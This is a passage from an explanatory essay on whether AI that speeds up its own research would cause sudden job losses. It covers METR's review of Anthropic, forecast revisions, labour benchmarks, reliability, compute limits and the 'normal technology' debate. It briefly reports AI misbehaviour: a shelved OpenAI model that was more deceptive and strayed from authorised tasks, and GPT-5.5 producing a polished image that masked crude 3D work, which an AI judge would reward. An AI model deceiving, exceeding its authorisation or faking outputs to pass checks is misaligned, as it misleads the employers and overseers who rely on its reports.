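In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled its pace. METR reviewed the section on automated research and agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the company's previous report, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk in February was very low.

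By November, Anthropic had changed its position, saying in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it, based on METR's finding that progress has roughly doubled and that AI is probably the main reason.

Much of this dispute is about how to read the policy. METR guessed that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, and Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic is slightly below the threshold if AI has to produce the whole doubling, but roughly at it if progress has to double and AI only has to be a plausible explanation.

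The ratio also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with a period in which Anthropic was improving fairly slowly. The policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if that rate was higher than METR's baseline, the ratio falls below two. But the policy also counts a doubling that the company only expects, which makes the threshold easier to meet. METR's estimate is so uncertain that the public evidence cannot show whether Anthropic has met the threshold.

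### A point on a curve

The exact day on which research reaches twice its old pace would not matter much. If the pace rose smoothly over four months from 1.9 to 2.1 times the old rate, the models would improve by almost exactly as much on the day it passed 2 as on the day before. Anthropic treats the threshold as an early warning. According to the passage Mowshowitz quotes from its August report, the company is most worried about compounding progress that raises effective compute by a factor of 10³ to 10¹⁰ within a year. Effective compute combines training compute with software efficiency, so training a model on the same chips with software twice as efficient counts as doubling the compute.

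Anthropic's year at double the old pace scores only one year in total on AI Impacts' measure. The measure compares each data point with the last, so models released two months apart score only two months each. The pace could stay doubled for decades without producing a larger jump between releases. To score ten years in one year, a laboratory would have to progress 11 times as fast as before. Under Cotra's assumptions about compute and labour, its researchers would have to work roughly 260 to 440 times as fast, and faster still if ideas got harder to find.

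The measure also works poorly for a field that moves as fast as AI. Suppose effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, with software and training compute each contributing roughly a threefold increase. A thousandfold increase in one year would then be three years of progress, or a discontinuity of two years. A ten-billion-fold increase would be a discontinuity of nine years, still just below the level AI Impacts calls moderate. Progress could therefore be fast enough to alarm Anthropic without counting as a notable discontinuity, and a low score would not mean that jobs are safe from the resulting models.

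A good reply to the point about curves is that crossing a threshold may change what happens next. Cotra argues that researchers who have already doubled their pace will speed up further as AI models improve. But the growth models don't identify a doubling as the tipping point, and acceleration could become self-sustaining before or after it. METR's finding is good evidence that the feedback exists, but much weaker evidence that it can sustain itself.

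People's decisions can also turn a smooth trend into a sudden change. A company that decided its AI systems were better researchers than its staff could move most of its experiment compute to them in a week, even if the AI had improved only slightly since the week before. A threshold written into a policy could have the opposite effect by making a company pause to improve its security. Mowshowitz doubts that companies will always keep such commitments, and expects that a company that crosses a threshold and sees no apparent harm will change the threshold or find a way to ignore it.

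### What a true break would look like

The table shows how large a jump would have to be if it happened within one month. The index is invented, and the other two rows use rates of progress close to recent estimates.

| Measure | Ordinary month | One-year discontinuity | Ten-year discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability index gaining 10 points a year | 0.8 points | 11 points | 101 points |
| Task length, now 16 hours and doubling every 4 months | rises to 19 hours | rises to 150 hours | rises to 20 billion hours |
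| Software efficiency tripling every year | 1.1 times | 3.3 times | 65,000 times |

A one-year jump in task length would be a more useful warning sign than a ten-year jump. Looking for a ten-year jump isn't sensible, because it would mean tasks of twenty billion hours, or about ten million years of full-time work. The clearest recent candidate for a discontinuity is Claude Mythos Preview. If it delivered a little over eight months of progress in two, that would be a discontinuity of about six months. Anthropic believes AI research automation did not cause that jump.

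Scores on a single test can be misleading because they often jump while ability rises steadily. A score rises quickly once models reach the level that most of the questions require, then levels off near the maximum. On SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software problems, the best score went from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9% with Mythos Preview. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce the results of published research, it went from 21.5% to 95.5% in 15 months. A discontinuity would appear in many unrelated tests at once, including some on which earlier models had barely scored, and extra training compute would not explain it. Results from later models would then show whether the pace had changed permanently.

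Task length has a similar problem at the top of its range. Anthropic reports that the length of task AI can complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months before. That is about 1.75 times as fast, which doesn't require a jump to explain. METR found that Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. A model that suddenly managed 150 hours might have received the same estimate. Fithian found that tasks differ unevenly in difficulty, so an apparent change of pace could also come from the tasks themselves.

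The amount of code or the number of papers would be a poor measure of research progress, since Anthropic's engineers added eight times as much code while progress only doubled. A better measure would be how much compute a company needs to match an existing model. If training efficiency triples every year, a single discovery that made training 10 to 50 times as efficient, as the Transformer did at large scale, would be worth about two to three and a half years of progress. The Transformer's gains appeared gradually as companies trained larger models, but several discoveries of that size in one year, all usable at once, would be a discontinuity. A laboratory could keep them secret, though, and outsiders would see only that its models had become better or cheaper.

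### How the forecasts moved in 2026

The AI Futures Project publishes its members' median forecasts for when each milestone will arrive. These are Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's forecasts for Automated Coder.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Most of the change came in April. Task length had kept growing quickly with new models, and both forecasters shortened their estimates of its doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo and colleagues also gave some weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting that research would soon be automated, although many other researchers expected this to happen later.

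The forecast dates moved less in August, and they remain very uncertain. Lifland gave a 10% chance that Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would not arrive until after October 2070. All these forecasts assume that companies go as fast as they technically can.

The November revision was much larger, and METR's assessment of Anthropic was the biggest single reason for it. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50% chance of Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Now all the authors expect it in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, and they give a 35–65% chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028. The chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November had been less than 4% under their model. They had not settled on an explanation for the error when they published.

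Several checks on the new forecast give different dates. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027, and extending staff estimates of labour uplift gives mid-2028. Keeping only the model runs that matched METR's finding gives a middle date of February 2027. The later dates mostly leave out further acceleration from automation, so they may be too late.

These methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because most of them use figures from Anthropic. If the company's true speedup is nearer 1.3 than 2, the main reason for the revision disappears. The forecasters also know that Google DeepMind reported no overall acceleration only weeks earlier. Their revision is a reasonable response to surprising evidence, but it relies heavily on one uncertain measurement at one company.

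Mowshowitz was less surprised by METR's result and thought people who sharply changed their minds had been mistaken before. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, for instance, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

Clark made his forecast in May, before METR began its assessment. He put the chance of AI that could build its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, and The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* puts his figure for 2027 at 30%. He based this mainly on public evidence, including rapid gains on software and research benchmarks. Clark wrote that AI could not yet produce radical new ideas, but argued, as he later did with Favaro, that most progress does not need them. His forecast therefore depends on how far a laboratory can get on engineering alone. If new ideas become necessary, progress could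 stall even after AI has automated nearly all of today's work.

The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, reached a similar date by extrapolating Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does. On that trend, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could be close to doing all of it by the end of that year.

The AI Futures Project has predicted both faster and slower progress than occurred. Events at first moved more slowly than in *AI 2027*. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated the real pace at roughly 65% of the scenario's, and in August the group estimated 70–90%. But coding agents had improved faster in the months before April than the forecasters expected, and Lifland and colleagues calculate that by November the speedup implied by METR's figures was five months ahead of the scenario.

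Forecasters who underestimated coding agents may also be underestimating automated research. But a computer can check whether an AI has finished a coding task, while the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone depends on a hypothetical choice that no company will ever have to make. People could therefore still be arguing about whether it had been reached long after the forecast date.

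## What separates a laboratory milestone from AI that can do a job

A laboratory that reached the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone would rather rely on AI than on the world's best human researchers. An insurance company could not put that AI to work immediately. The system would also have to be good at insurance work, and reliable enough that nobody had to check everything it did. The laboratory would need enough computing power to run it for many customers, and would have to decide to sell it. Any of these steps could take months or years, however quickly the laboratory reached the milestone.

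### From AI research to other work

AI skill is uneven even within AI research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports company figures on OpenAI's coding agents. Working without help, the agents finished 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models). A Superhuman AI Researcher would have closed most of these gaps, because research depends on these skills, but it could reach that milestone and still lack the skills needed for architecture or accounting.

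Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in *Remote Labor Index* (2025) to test AI on commissioned freelance work. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes its design. The 240 projects come from 358 freelancers on Upwork and include product design, architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human reviewers compare the AI's work with the professional's and count it as a success only if a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good as the professional's.

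The best agent successfully completed 2.5% of projects when the index came out in October 2025. By July 2026 the rate was 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of the gain may come from better test conditions. The newer agents had up to 24 hours per project and a second agent to criticise their drafts, and Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since, so the best agents of December 2026 would probably score higher.

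AI also has trouble judging this work, which makes it hard to train models to do it. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with people on the overall success rate of older models, about 3%. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude. Only someone who opened the 3D file would notice. If a laboratory used such a judge to train its next model, it would reward the model for faking pictures.

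Even a high score would not mean AI could do a freelancer's whole job. The index leaves out projects that involve dealing with clients, and *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks in this and similar tests are well defined and fairly self-contained. On the other hand, the index includes a lot of visual design, which needs software that AI operates badly. Early successes included report writing and data retrieval, which are closer to what many office workers do.

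### The MIT study of everyday tasks

AI does much better on smaller pieces of work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested it on tasks from almost every American occupation. Researchers at MIT FutureTech began with the 18,786 tasks in a US Department of Labor database and kept those for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of each task, with all the information needed to complete them. The results so far cover 6,648 tasks.

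Forty-one models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, wrote answers of up to 700 words. The raters had at least six months' experience in the occupation and did not know that AI had written the answers. Each rater scored five models' answers to the same example from 1 to 9, as a manager would judge them. A score of 7 meant the answer was just good enough to use without edits, 8 meant it matched an average worker's, and 9 meant it was better than an average worker's.

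Of about 60,000 ratings, 60% were at least 7, 50% were at least 8, and 27% were 9. The share of usable answers ranged from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the study covered only tasks AI could answer in writing.

Mertens and colleagues studied how AI's success rate varies with the length of a task to learn whether workers would see its abilities arrive suddenly. If success falls steeply with length, a model can do nearly every task below a certain length and almost none above it. A better model raises that limit, and people whose tasks were just beyond it see AI go from almost always failing to almost always succeeding. The researchers call this a crashing wave. If length makes little difference, a better model is slightly better at everything, which they call a rising tide.

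The study found a rising tide, with newer models improving by similar amounts on short and long tasks. When a task was ten times as long, the success rate fell only from 60% to about 53%. The slope for METR's software and research tasks is four times as steep, so the same increase in length would lower the rate from 60% to about 34%. For tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If that pace continued, AI would produce usable answers to most of the tasks 88–97% of the time by 2030.

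AI performance on the Remote Labor Index doesn't decline as tasks get longer either. METR's time horizon for software tasks is therefore probably a poor guide to when AI will be able to do a particular office job.

### Whether the smooth rise could break

A flat slope rules out AI suddenly mastering tasks in order of length, but AI could still master them suddenly in some other order. If AI always succeeded at 60% of tasks and always failed at the rest, and a few tasks moved from failure to success each month, the average success rate would rise smoothly even though each task had changed overnight. The MIT data can't show whether this is happening or AI is slowly improving on every task, because they contain at most ten ratings of any one task, five for each of two examples. Even if tasks do change overnight, a job made up of twenty of them would change gradually unless AI mastered most of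 them together. Success rates rose by similar amounts in most groups of occupations, so there is no sign that this has happened to a whole field.

The study also ends too early to show what a research breakthrough would do. Its newest models date from August 2025, before the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. Mertens and colleagues describe their forecast as an upper bound because they expect growth in computing power and algorithms to slow. That description is hard to defend if AI has started to speed up its own development. On their curve, success at hour-and-a-half tasks would take about five years to rise from 70% to 93%. At twice the pace it would take two and a half years, and at ten times the pace, six months. The rise would be smooth in every case, but at the fastest pace workers would have very little time to adapt.

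Results on the Remote Labor Index suggest that AI can already improve much faster on some kinds of work than the MIT trend shows. That trend is based on the odds of success, meaning successes divided by failures. For the best models, these odds rose about 1.6-fold in 15 months on the 90-minute tasks. On the index, they rose about sevenfold in roughly eight months, although better tools and larger budgets helped.

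The MIT success rates also make automation look closer than it is. The models received everything they needed in the prompt and never had to open a file, find a missing figure or ask a colleague what the request meant. In Murray's *How will AI automation hit*, Mertens warns against assuming that companies could automate the same share of tasks today.

### Getting it right every time

If 70% of an AI system's answers are usable, someone still has to read all of them, because nobody knows in advance which 30% are bad. Google researchers measured this problem on easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026). They wrote 136 sets of four closely related questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and gave each question to 18 models six times. They then calculated how often each model is right on a single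 try, and how often it would get all four versions right four times each, or 16 correct answers out of 16.

The last column of the table shows what the second figure would be if every try carried the same independent risk of error.

| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 | All 16, if errors were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
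| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The top five models were right 96–98% of the time on one try but averaged only 86% on all 16. That average would be much lower if errors were random, but models tend to miss the same questions repeatedly. Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall to questions that a model missed all six times.

Repeated errors are easier for an employer to handle than random ones, because a trial can reveal them and a person can take over that part of the work. But a small change can turn a question a model can answer into one it can't. In one set of four versions of a question, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while almost all their answers to the other three were right. A company that tested AI on last year's invoices might therefore learn little about how it would handle a supplier's new layout.

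AI may make fewer errors in everyday work than on this test, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. The test also doesn't show that AI is less reliable than people. Human testers got 91% of the original questions right without calculators or other tools, but nobody measured how consistent they were across the variants. Firms already have procedures for catching human mistakes, but AI makes different ones. Errors in reading images accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, whereas the human testers found images easiest.

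More thinking time helps with some tasks more than others. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, its score for 16 correct answers rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. This suggests that work that depends on plans, photographs or crowded screens may need better vision as well as better reasoning.

Steady gains in reliability could also change work abruptly. If a task has 50 steps and any uncorrected mistake ruins the result, AI that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 61% of these tasks correctly, and a person has to check them all. At 99.9% it completes 95%, and the employer may decide to check only a sample. A small gain in accuracy could remove the need for most of the checkers, after years in which AI had seemed impressive but needed constant supervision.

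### Running millions of AI workers

A company that wanted to replace millions of people would have to run millions of AI workers at once. Dividing its total output capacity by the amount one worker uses gives a rough estimate of how many it could run. Chan and colleagues' figures for OpenAI, 10 trillion tokens a day in total and 500,000 for each AI researcher, gave 20 million. Other work might need many more tokens per worker, especially if AI attempts each task several times and checks the results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the heaviest-using tenth of the company's researchers were each using more than $7,000 worth of AI a day at customer prices.

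The following calculation is only an illustration. It assumes that OpenAI uses all its capacity for AI workers, leaving none for research or existing customers. The last column applies the growth reported in Epoch AI's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026), which estimates growth across all the world's AI chips in the year to mid-2026.

| Tokens per worker per day | AI workers now | After a year of 4.6-fold growth |
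|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 20 million | 92 million |
| 5 million | 2 million | 9.2 million |
| 50 million | 200,000 | 920,000 |

In the top row, computing power would cause hardly any delay. In the bottom row, the company would need about three years at that rate of growth to reach 20 million workers. Epoch AI expects growth to slow. It also estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If total capacity grew at that rate, the same expansion would take five years. A shortage of computing power on this scale would make job losses gradual, because the first AI workers would go to whoever paid most for them.

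Cost can limit the use of AI workers even when enough computing capacity is available. If Fable 5 spent its whole $150 budget on every Remote Labor Index project, each success would cost about $950, because five out of six attempts fail. The average project cost $633 when a professional did it. Many attempts probably cost less than $150, but the $950 also leaves out the wages of whoever checks which results are good. Higher reliability would therefore make AI workers cheaper, even if the price of computing stayed the same.

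### The decision to release

A laboratory may also decide not to sell a model that works. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. Both faults would worry an employer giving a system access to its accounts. OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

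Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, that Anthropic would not make new frontier models generally available until it had better filters against misuse. The pause has no fixed end date. A few days earlier, Axios had reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

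Companies sometimes release models despite their dangerous abilities. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though it was the first model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, after adding protections against misuse and unauthorised actions. Governments can restrict a model after its release. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and the US government restricted it within days, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. The restrictions, since lifted, interrupted testing on the Remote Labor Index after 218 of the 240 projects, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). An employer who had already replaced staff with Fable 5 could have suddenly lost access to it, which is a good reason to keep some people who can do the work.

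Holding a model back delays its effect on jobs but can make that effect more abrupt. Research continues in the meantime. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August, the computing power assigned to them fell by 59% in a week, but increased use of other models made up for about 85% of the drop. If a laboratory improves its models for a year without releasing any, customers get a year's progress on the day it finally releases one, even though there was no sudden jump inside the laboratory. The laboratory could also use the withheld model in its own businesses, as Hanson's imaginary UberTool does, and compete with employers who can't buy it.

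### Whether a superhuman researcher could remove the obstacles

All these delays could be shorter if a superhuman research system helped solve the remaining problems, instead of people solving them alone at their usual speed. OpenAI expects an automated researcher to reduce the cost of advanced AI and do safety research.

A self-improving AI system could probably help most with running capacity. If it made AI workers ten times as efficient, the company in the bottom row of the table could run 2 million of them on the same chips instead of 200,000. It could also improve reliability by generating thousands of variants of a task, finding the ones that models fail and training on those. Fixing visual errors may require a new method, but such a system would be built to invent new methods.

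Transfer to other work would be slower where only people can judge the results. A superhuman researcher could not work out from first principles what an insurer's clients will accept, but the laboratory could pay people to tell it. MIT FutureTech gathered its 60,000 usable ratings through an online platform in about ten months, even though it had to replace 43% of the data it first collected. A company with far more money could do this faster, so the lack of human feedback might delay transfer by months rather than decades for work that people can judge quickly from a finished document. The delay would be longer for work such as a pension plan or a marketing strategy, where nobody knows for years whether the advice was good.

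A system that is better at research might take longer to release. It could invent new safety tests, but the laboratory would have to decide whether to trust tests designed by the system it was testing. OpenAI warns that more capable systems can be harder to monitor, and that safety research may not keep up with them. A laboratory that took this warning seriously could delay releasing a superhuman AI researcher for much longer than OpenAI's customers waited for a replacement for GPT-6.1 Astra.

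## Why workplaces may change slowly even if AI does not

An insurer that buys a capable and reliable AI system still has to decide who checks its work, who answers for its mistakes and how much of the business to rebuild around it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor expect such changes to take decades across the economy, however fast research advances. Their use of "normal" allows for large effects, and Narayanan puts AI on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

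### Four stages with different speeds

The essay distinguishes four things that people often confuse. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation is the development of products that use them. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of that use. For a disruptive technology, diffusion can include changes to firms' structures, social norms and laws. In his 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan divided the path from invention to widespread use into four stages. The last two are early adoption, when people learn to use the products, and adaptation, when organisations reorganise around them.

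| Stage | Electricity in factories | AI in software |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | The principles of electromagnetism | Language models |
| Innovation | Electric motors | Coding agents |
| Early adoption | Motors turning the old machinery | Programmers finding out how best to use agents |
| Adaptation | Factories rebuilt around the motor | Unknown |

Programmers at first mostly tried "vibe coding", which means describing a program to the AI and accepting what it writes. They have since found more careful ways to use agents on software that customers depend on. Narayanan counts both as early adoption. He speculates that adaptation might mean firms stop buying one program made for millions of users and have AI write a different one for each team, so that customers do much of the software industry's work themselves. But he is confident that adaptation takes decades, and he said in July 2026 that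 it had not really started even in software.

OpenAI reported that many of its staff felt their jobs had changed fundamentally within two months, which does not fit well with the idea that workplaces change slowly. Adoption is unusually easy at an AI company, because its staff understand the tool and want to use it. Still, a person's daily work can evidently change long before the industry around it does.

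### How factories switched to electricity

The expectation that workplaces will take decades to change comes from history, especially the work of the economic historian Paul David. In *Computer and Dynamo*, he compared the computer with the dynamo, a machine that generates electric current, to explain why computers had raised measured productivity so slowly.

Most nineteenth-century factories ran on a single steam engine or water wheel. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the engine or wheel turned long shafts that hung from the ceiling of every floor, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if a different order would have suited the work better. All the shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were running, and one breakdown could stop a whole room or the whole factory.

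Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883. For years, many just replaced the steam engine with a motor. In 1895, a visitor to a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, found motors in the basement turning the old shafts. One motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but nothing had changed on the factory floor. In plants that used a lot of power, steam usually remained cheaper. Around 1900, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*.

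Group drive came next, with each motor turning a short shaft for one group of machines. The large gains came later with unit drive, which gave every machine its own motor. Machines could then stand in the order in which materials moved through the plant, and owners could rearrange one department without stopping the rest. Factories also no longer needed strong walls to hold up heavy shafts, so owners could put up light, single-storey buildings.

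David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the delay largely to the old factories, which still worked well enough that replacing them was unprofitable. Electricity from regional utilities also did not become much cheaper until after 1914–17. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. For about three decades, manufacturing output had grown less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital that went into it, but in the 1920s it grew more than 5% a year faster.

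Forty years is therefore a poor guide to how long AI must take. Some of the delay came from the price of power. The surge that followed was partly due to the end of mass immigration from Europe, after which industrial wages, adjusted for prices, were 50–70% higher than a decade earlier and employers changed how they hired and used labour. Individual factories did not have to wait for the national surge to benefit. Damron, in *Gains from factory electrification*, studied manufacturers in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926 and found that those who electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those who did not.

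The speed with which the delay ended matters as much for jobs as its length. In the 1920s, productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major groups of industries at about the same time. According to figures in Devine's article, manufacturing output rose by 41% and hours worked by 25% between 1909 and 1919. Over the next ten years, output rose by 64% while hours fell by 5%. After a generation in which electricity barely showed in the statistics, factories stopped needing more labour to grow within a single decade.

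*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay, accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But it objects that the effects may be gradual only at first. The history of electricity is compatible with that objection, since manufacturers could have learned little about the 1920s from electricity's slow start.

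### What slows firms down

Few offices need new walls before they can use AI, so the brakes that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are mostly different ones.

AI often speeds up a step that was not delaying the work. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) describes this as a repeated finding. Earlier technology has already sped up the easy parts of many jobs, and the remaining slow parts are often held up by regulation or other factors outside the firm's control. An insurer that can draft a claims letter in seconds may still wait two weeks for someone to inspect the damaged roof. To gain much, it would have to redesign the whole claims process, which means getting several departments to agree on who does what.

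Much of a firm's knowledge is also tacit, meaning that employees have learned it from experience and nobody has written it down. A model therefore has to learn it through use rather than from documents, industry by industry and sometimes firm by firm. Privacy rules and business secrecy make it hard to pool the lessons.

AI learns more slowly from experience when its mistakes can cause harm. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, taught itself chess within hours by playing against itself, which was possible because losing a game harms no one. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let the cars drive in harder conditions and so produced better data for the next version. That loop took more than two decades because developers could expand the driving only as far as safety allowed. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss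 two separate delays: developers have to wait for real-world data, and people may refuse to have a system tested on them while it still has faults.

AI tools call for caution even after they have been tested before release. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One sign it relied on was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. Narayanan and Kapoor also compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as assessing the risk that someone will commit a crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods, and a major reason was that simple models are easier to check.

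In fields like these, the law slows adoption too. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the EU's AI Act imposes strict requirements on high-risk systems. Doctors who let a chatbot make a diagnosis remain liable for malpractice and bound by their professional codes. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. It is hard to tell how much trust, liability and regulation each contribute to that low figure, but a better model would not immediately change any of them.

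These constraints are weaker in a lot of office work. Nobody needs a licence to write advertisements, a bad draft does little harm, and the client can judge it quickly. Even the 2025 essay notes substantial job losses among copywriters. The argument for decades of delay therefore applies much more to surgeons than to people who write product descriptions.

### Why no laboratory milestone would end employment

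Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI methods could improve suddenly, but they argue that a better method changes only the first of the four stages. Somebody still has to turn it into products, and every firm has to fit those products into its work. The obstacles to adoption differ between industries, so a law that made it easier to use AI in medicine would not make it easier in accounting. Even if AI one day did every task that people do now, it would reach different industries at different times.

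In the keynote, Narayanan adds that economic change does not depend on AI reaching any new level of capability. He agrees that AGI is already here, if the term means AI capable of economically transformative work. Even if models stopped improving, firms would go on removing the obstacles to adoption for a couple of decades. The release of a better model, including one built by another AI, would therefore not determine when jobs disappear. He also expects people to use laws and politics to decide where AI may be used, though he does not consider this guaranteed.

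This is a good argument against most people losing their jobs on a single day, but a weaker one against heavy job losses over a few years. American factories also faced different obstacles in different industries, yet nearly all of the factories changed in the 1920s.

Narayanan allows a broad exception for a future discontinuity, such as one from recursive self-improvement. A footnote in the 2025 guide says that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. The guide also says that if the thesis is wrong, all of it probably is. Yet the original essay says the argument applies even if progress in AI methods speeds up without limit.

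These statements are consistent only if the exception means more than faster research. A discontinuity that produced only better models would not speed up product development, early adoption or adaptation, but one that produced AI able to build the products and reorganise the firms would. Narayanan does not say in the keynote what kind of discontinuity would defeat the framework. He has, however, changed his view of the trigger, recursive self-improvement. In September 2025 he and Kapoor thought the field was nowhere close to it, but by July 2026 he was calling it achievable in the lab.

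### AI that works like a remote employee

One objection is that firms may need to reorganise very little to use future AI. A remote employee reads the firm's email, uses its software, joins its calls and asks colleagues when something is unclear. Firms take on such people all the time, often within weeks. If AI could work the same way, an employer could put it in an existing job without changing the rest of the company.

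Narayanan replies that factory owners also hoped for a drop-in replacement. They put electric motors where steam engines had stood, and gained little until they redesigned the factory. This shows that firms may have to reorganise to get the full benefit of AI, but not that they must do so before they can cut jobs. Replacing the steam engine saved an owner some fuel at best, while AI that did an employee's whole job would save that employee's salary.

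The comparison also fails because factory owners had already paid for their steam engines, while employers must keep paying wages. Suppose a steam engine cost $2,000 a year to run. The owner could not recover its purchase price, so switching made sense only if a motor's total yearly cost, including its purchase, was below $2,000. If AI could do the work of a $60,000-a-year employee for $40,000, the employer would start saving almost at once, apart from severance pay and the cost of the changeover. The largest cause of delay in David and Wright's account is therefore much weaker for AI.

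Narayanan's better reply rests on the current state of the technology. He says an AI agent can currently be general-purpose, do high-stakes work, or work without a person in control, but only two of these at once. A trusted remote employee can do all three. The main obstacle is reliability, which he hopes will improve, so this reply may not hold for decades.

### Letting AI do the reorganising

If reorganising workplaces is the slow part, AI might do that too. The blogger theahura (2026) says in *AI is not a normal technology* that nobody has given a convincing reason why AI could not do any given thing a person can, including managing other AIs. If an AI lacks a skill, a company can pay people to be recorded at work and train the next model on the recordings. This would directly address the problem of tacit knowledge. The history of electricity is not a test of whether AI could do the reorganising,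 because a dynamo could not design a factory.

The forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* objects that Narayanan himself foresees chief executives being able to hand most of a company's big decisions to AI. If AI can plan that well, it is hard to see why people should need decades to plan how to introduce it.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer in the guide that many of the limits on AI lie outside the system, so AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. They add in the original essay that poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be worth using, which should lead firms to keep people in charge. In the keynote, Narayanan says that a world in which AI runs companies and hires and fires people would already be dystopian, whether or not the AI shared human values, and that policy should prevent it. That last answer is about what should happen, and a company that could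 halve its costs might try it anyway unless the law stopped it.

AI could probably shorten some of these delays a great deal. It could trace how a claim moves through an insurer, write the software that connects old systems, and interview staff about the exceptions nobody has written down, although staff who expected to lose their jobs might not cooperate. AI could do much less to speed up a clinical trial that has to follow patients for five years, or a legislature that has not changed the law. The guide gives the example of American air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though the disadvantages of not modernising it have become obvious. It is not clear that better engineering advice would have helped to modernise it.

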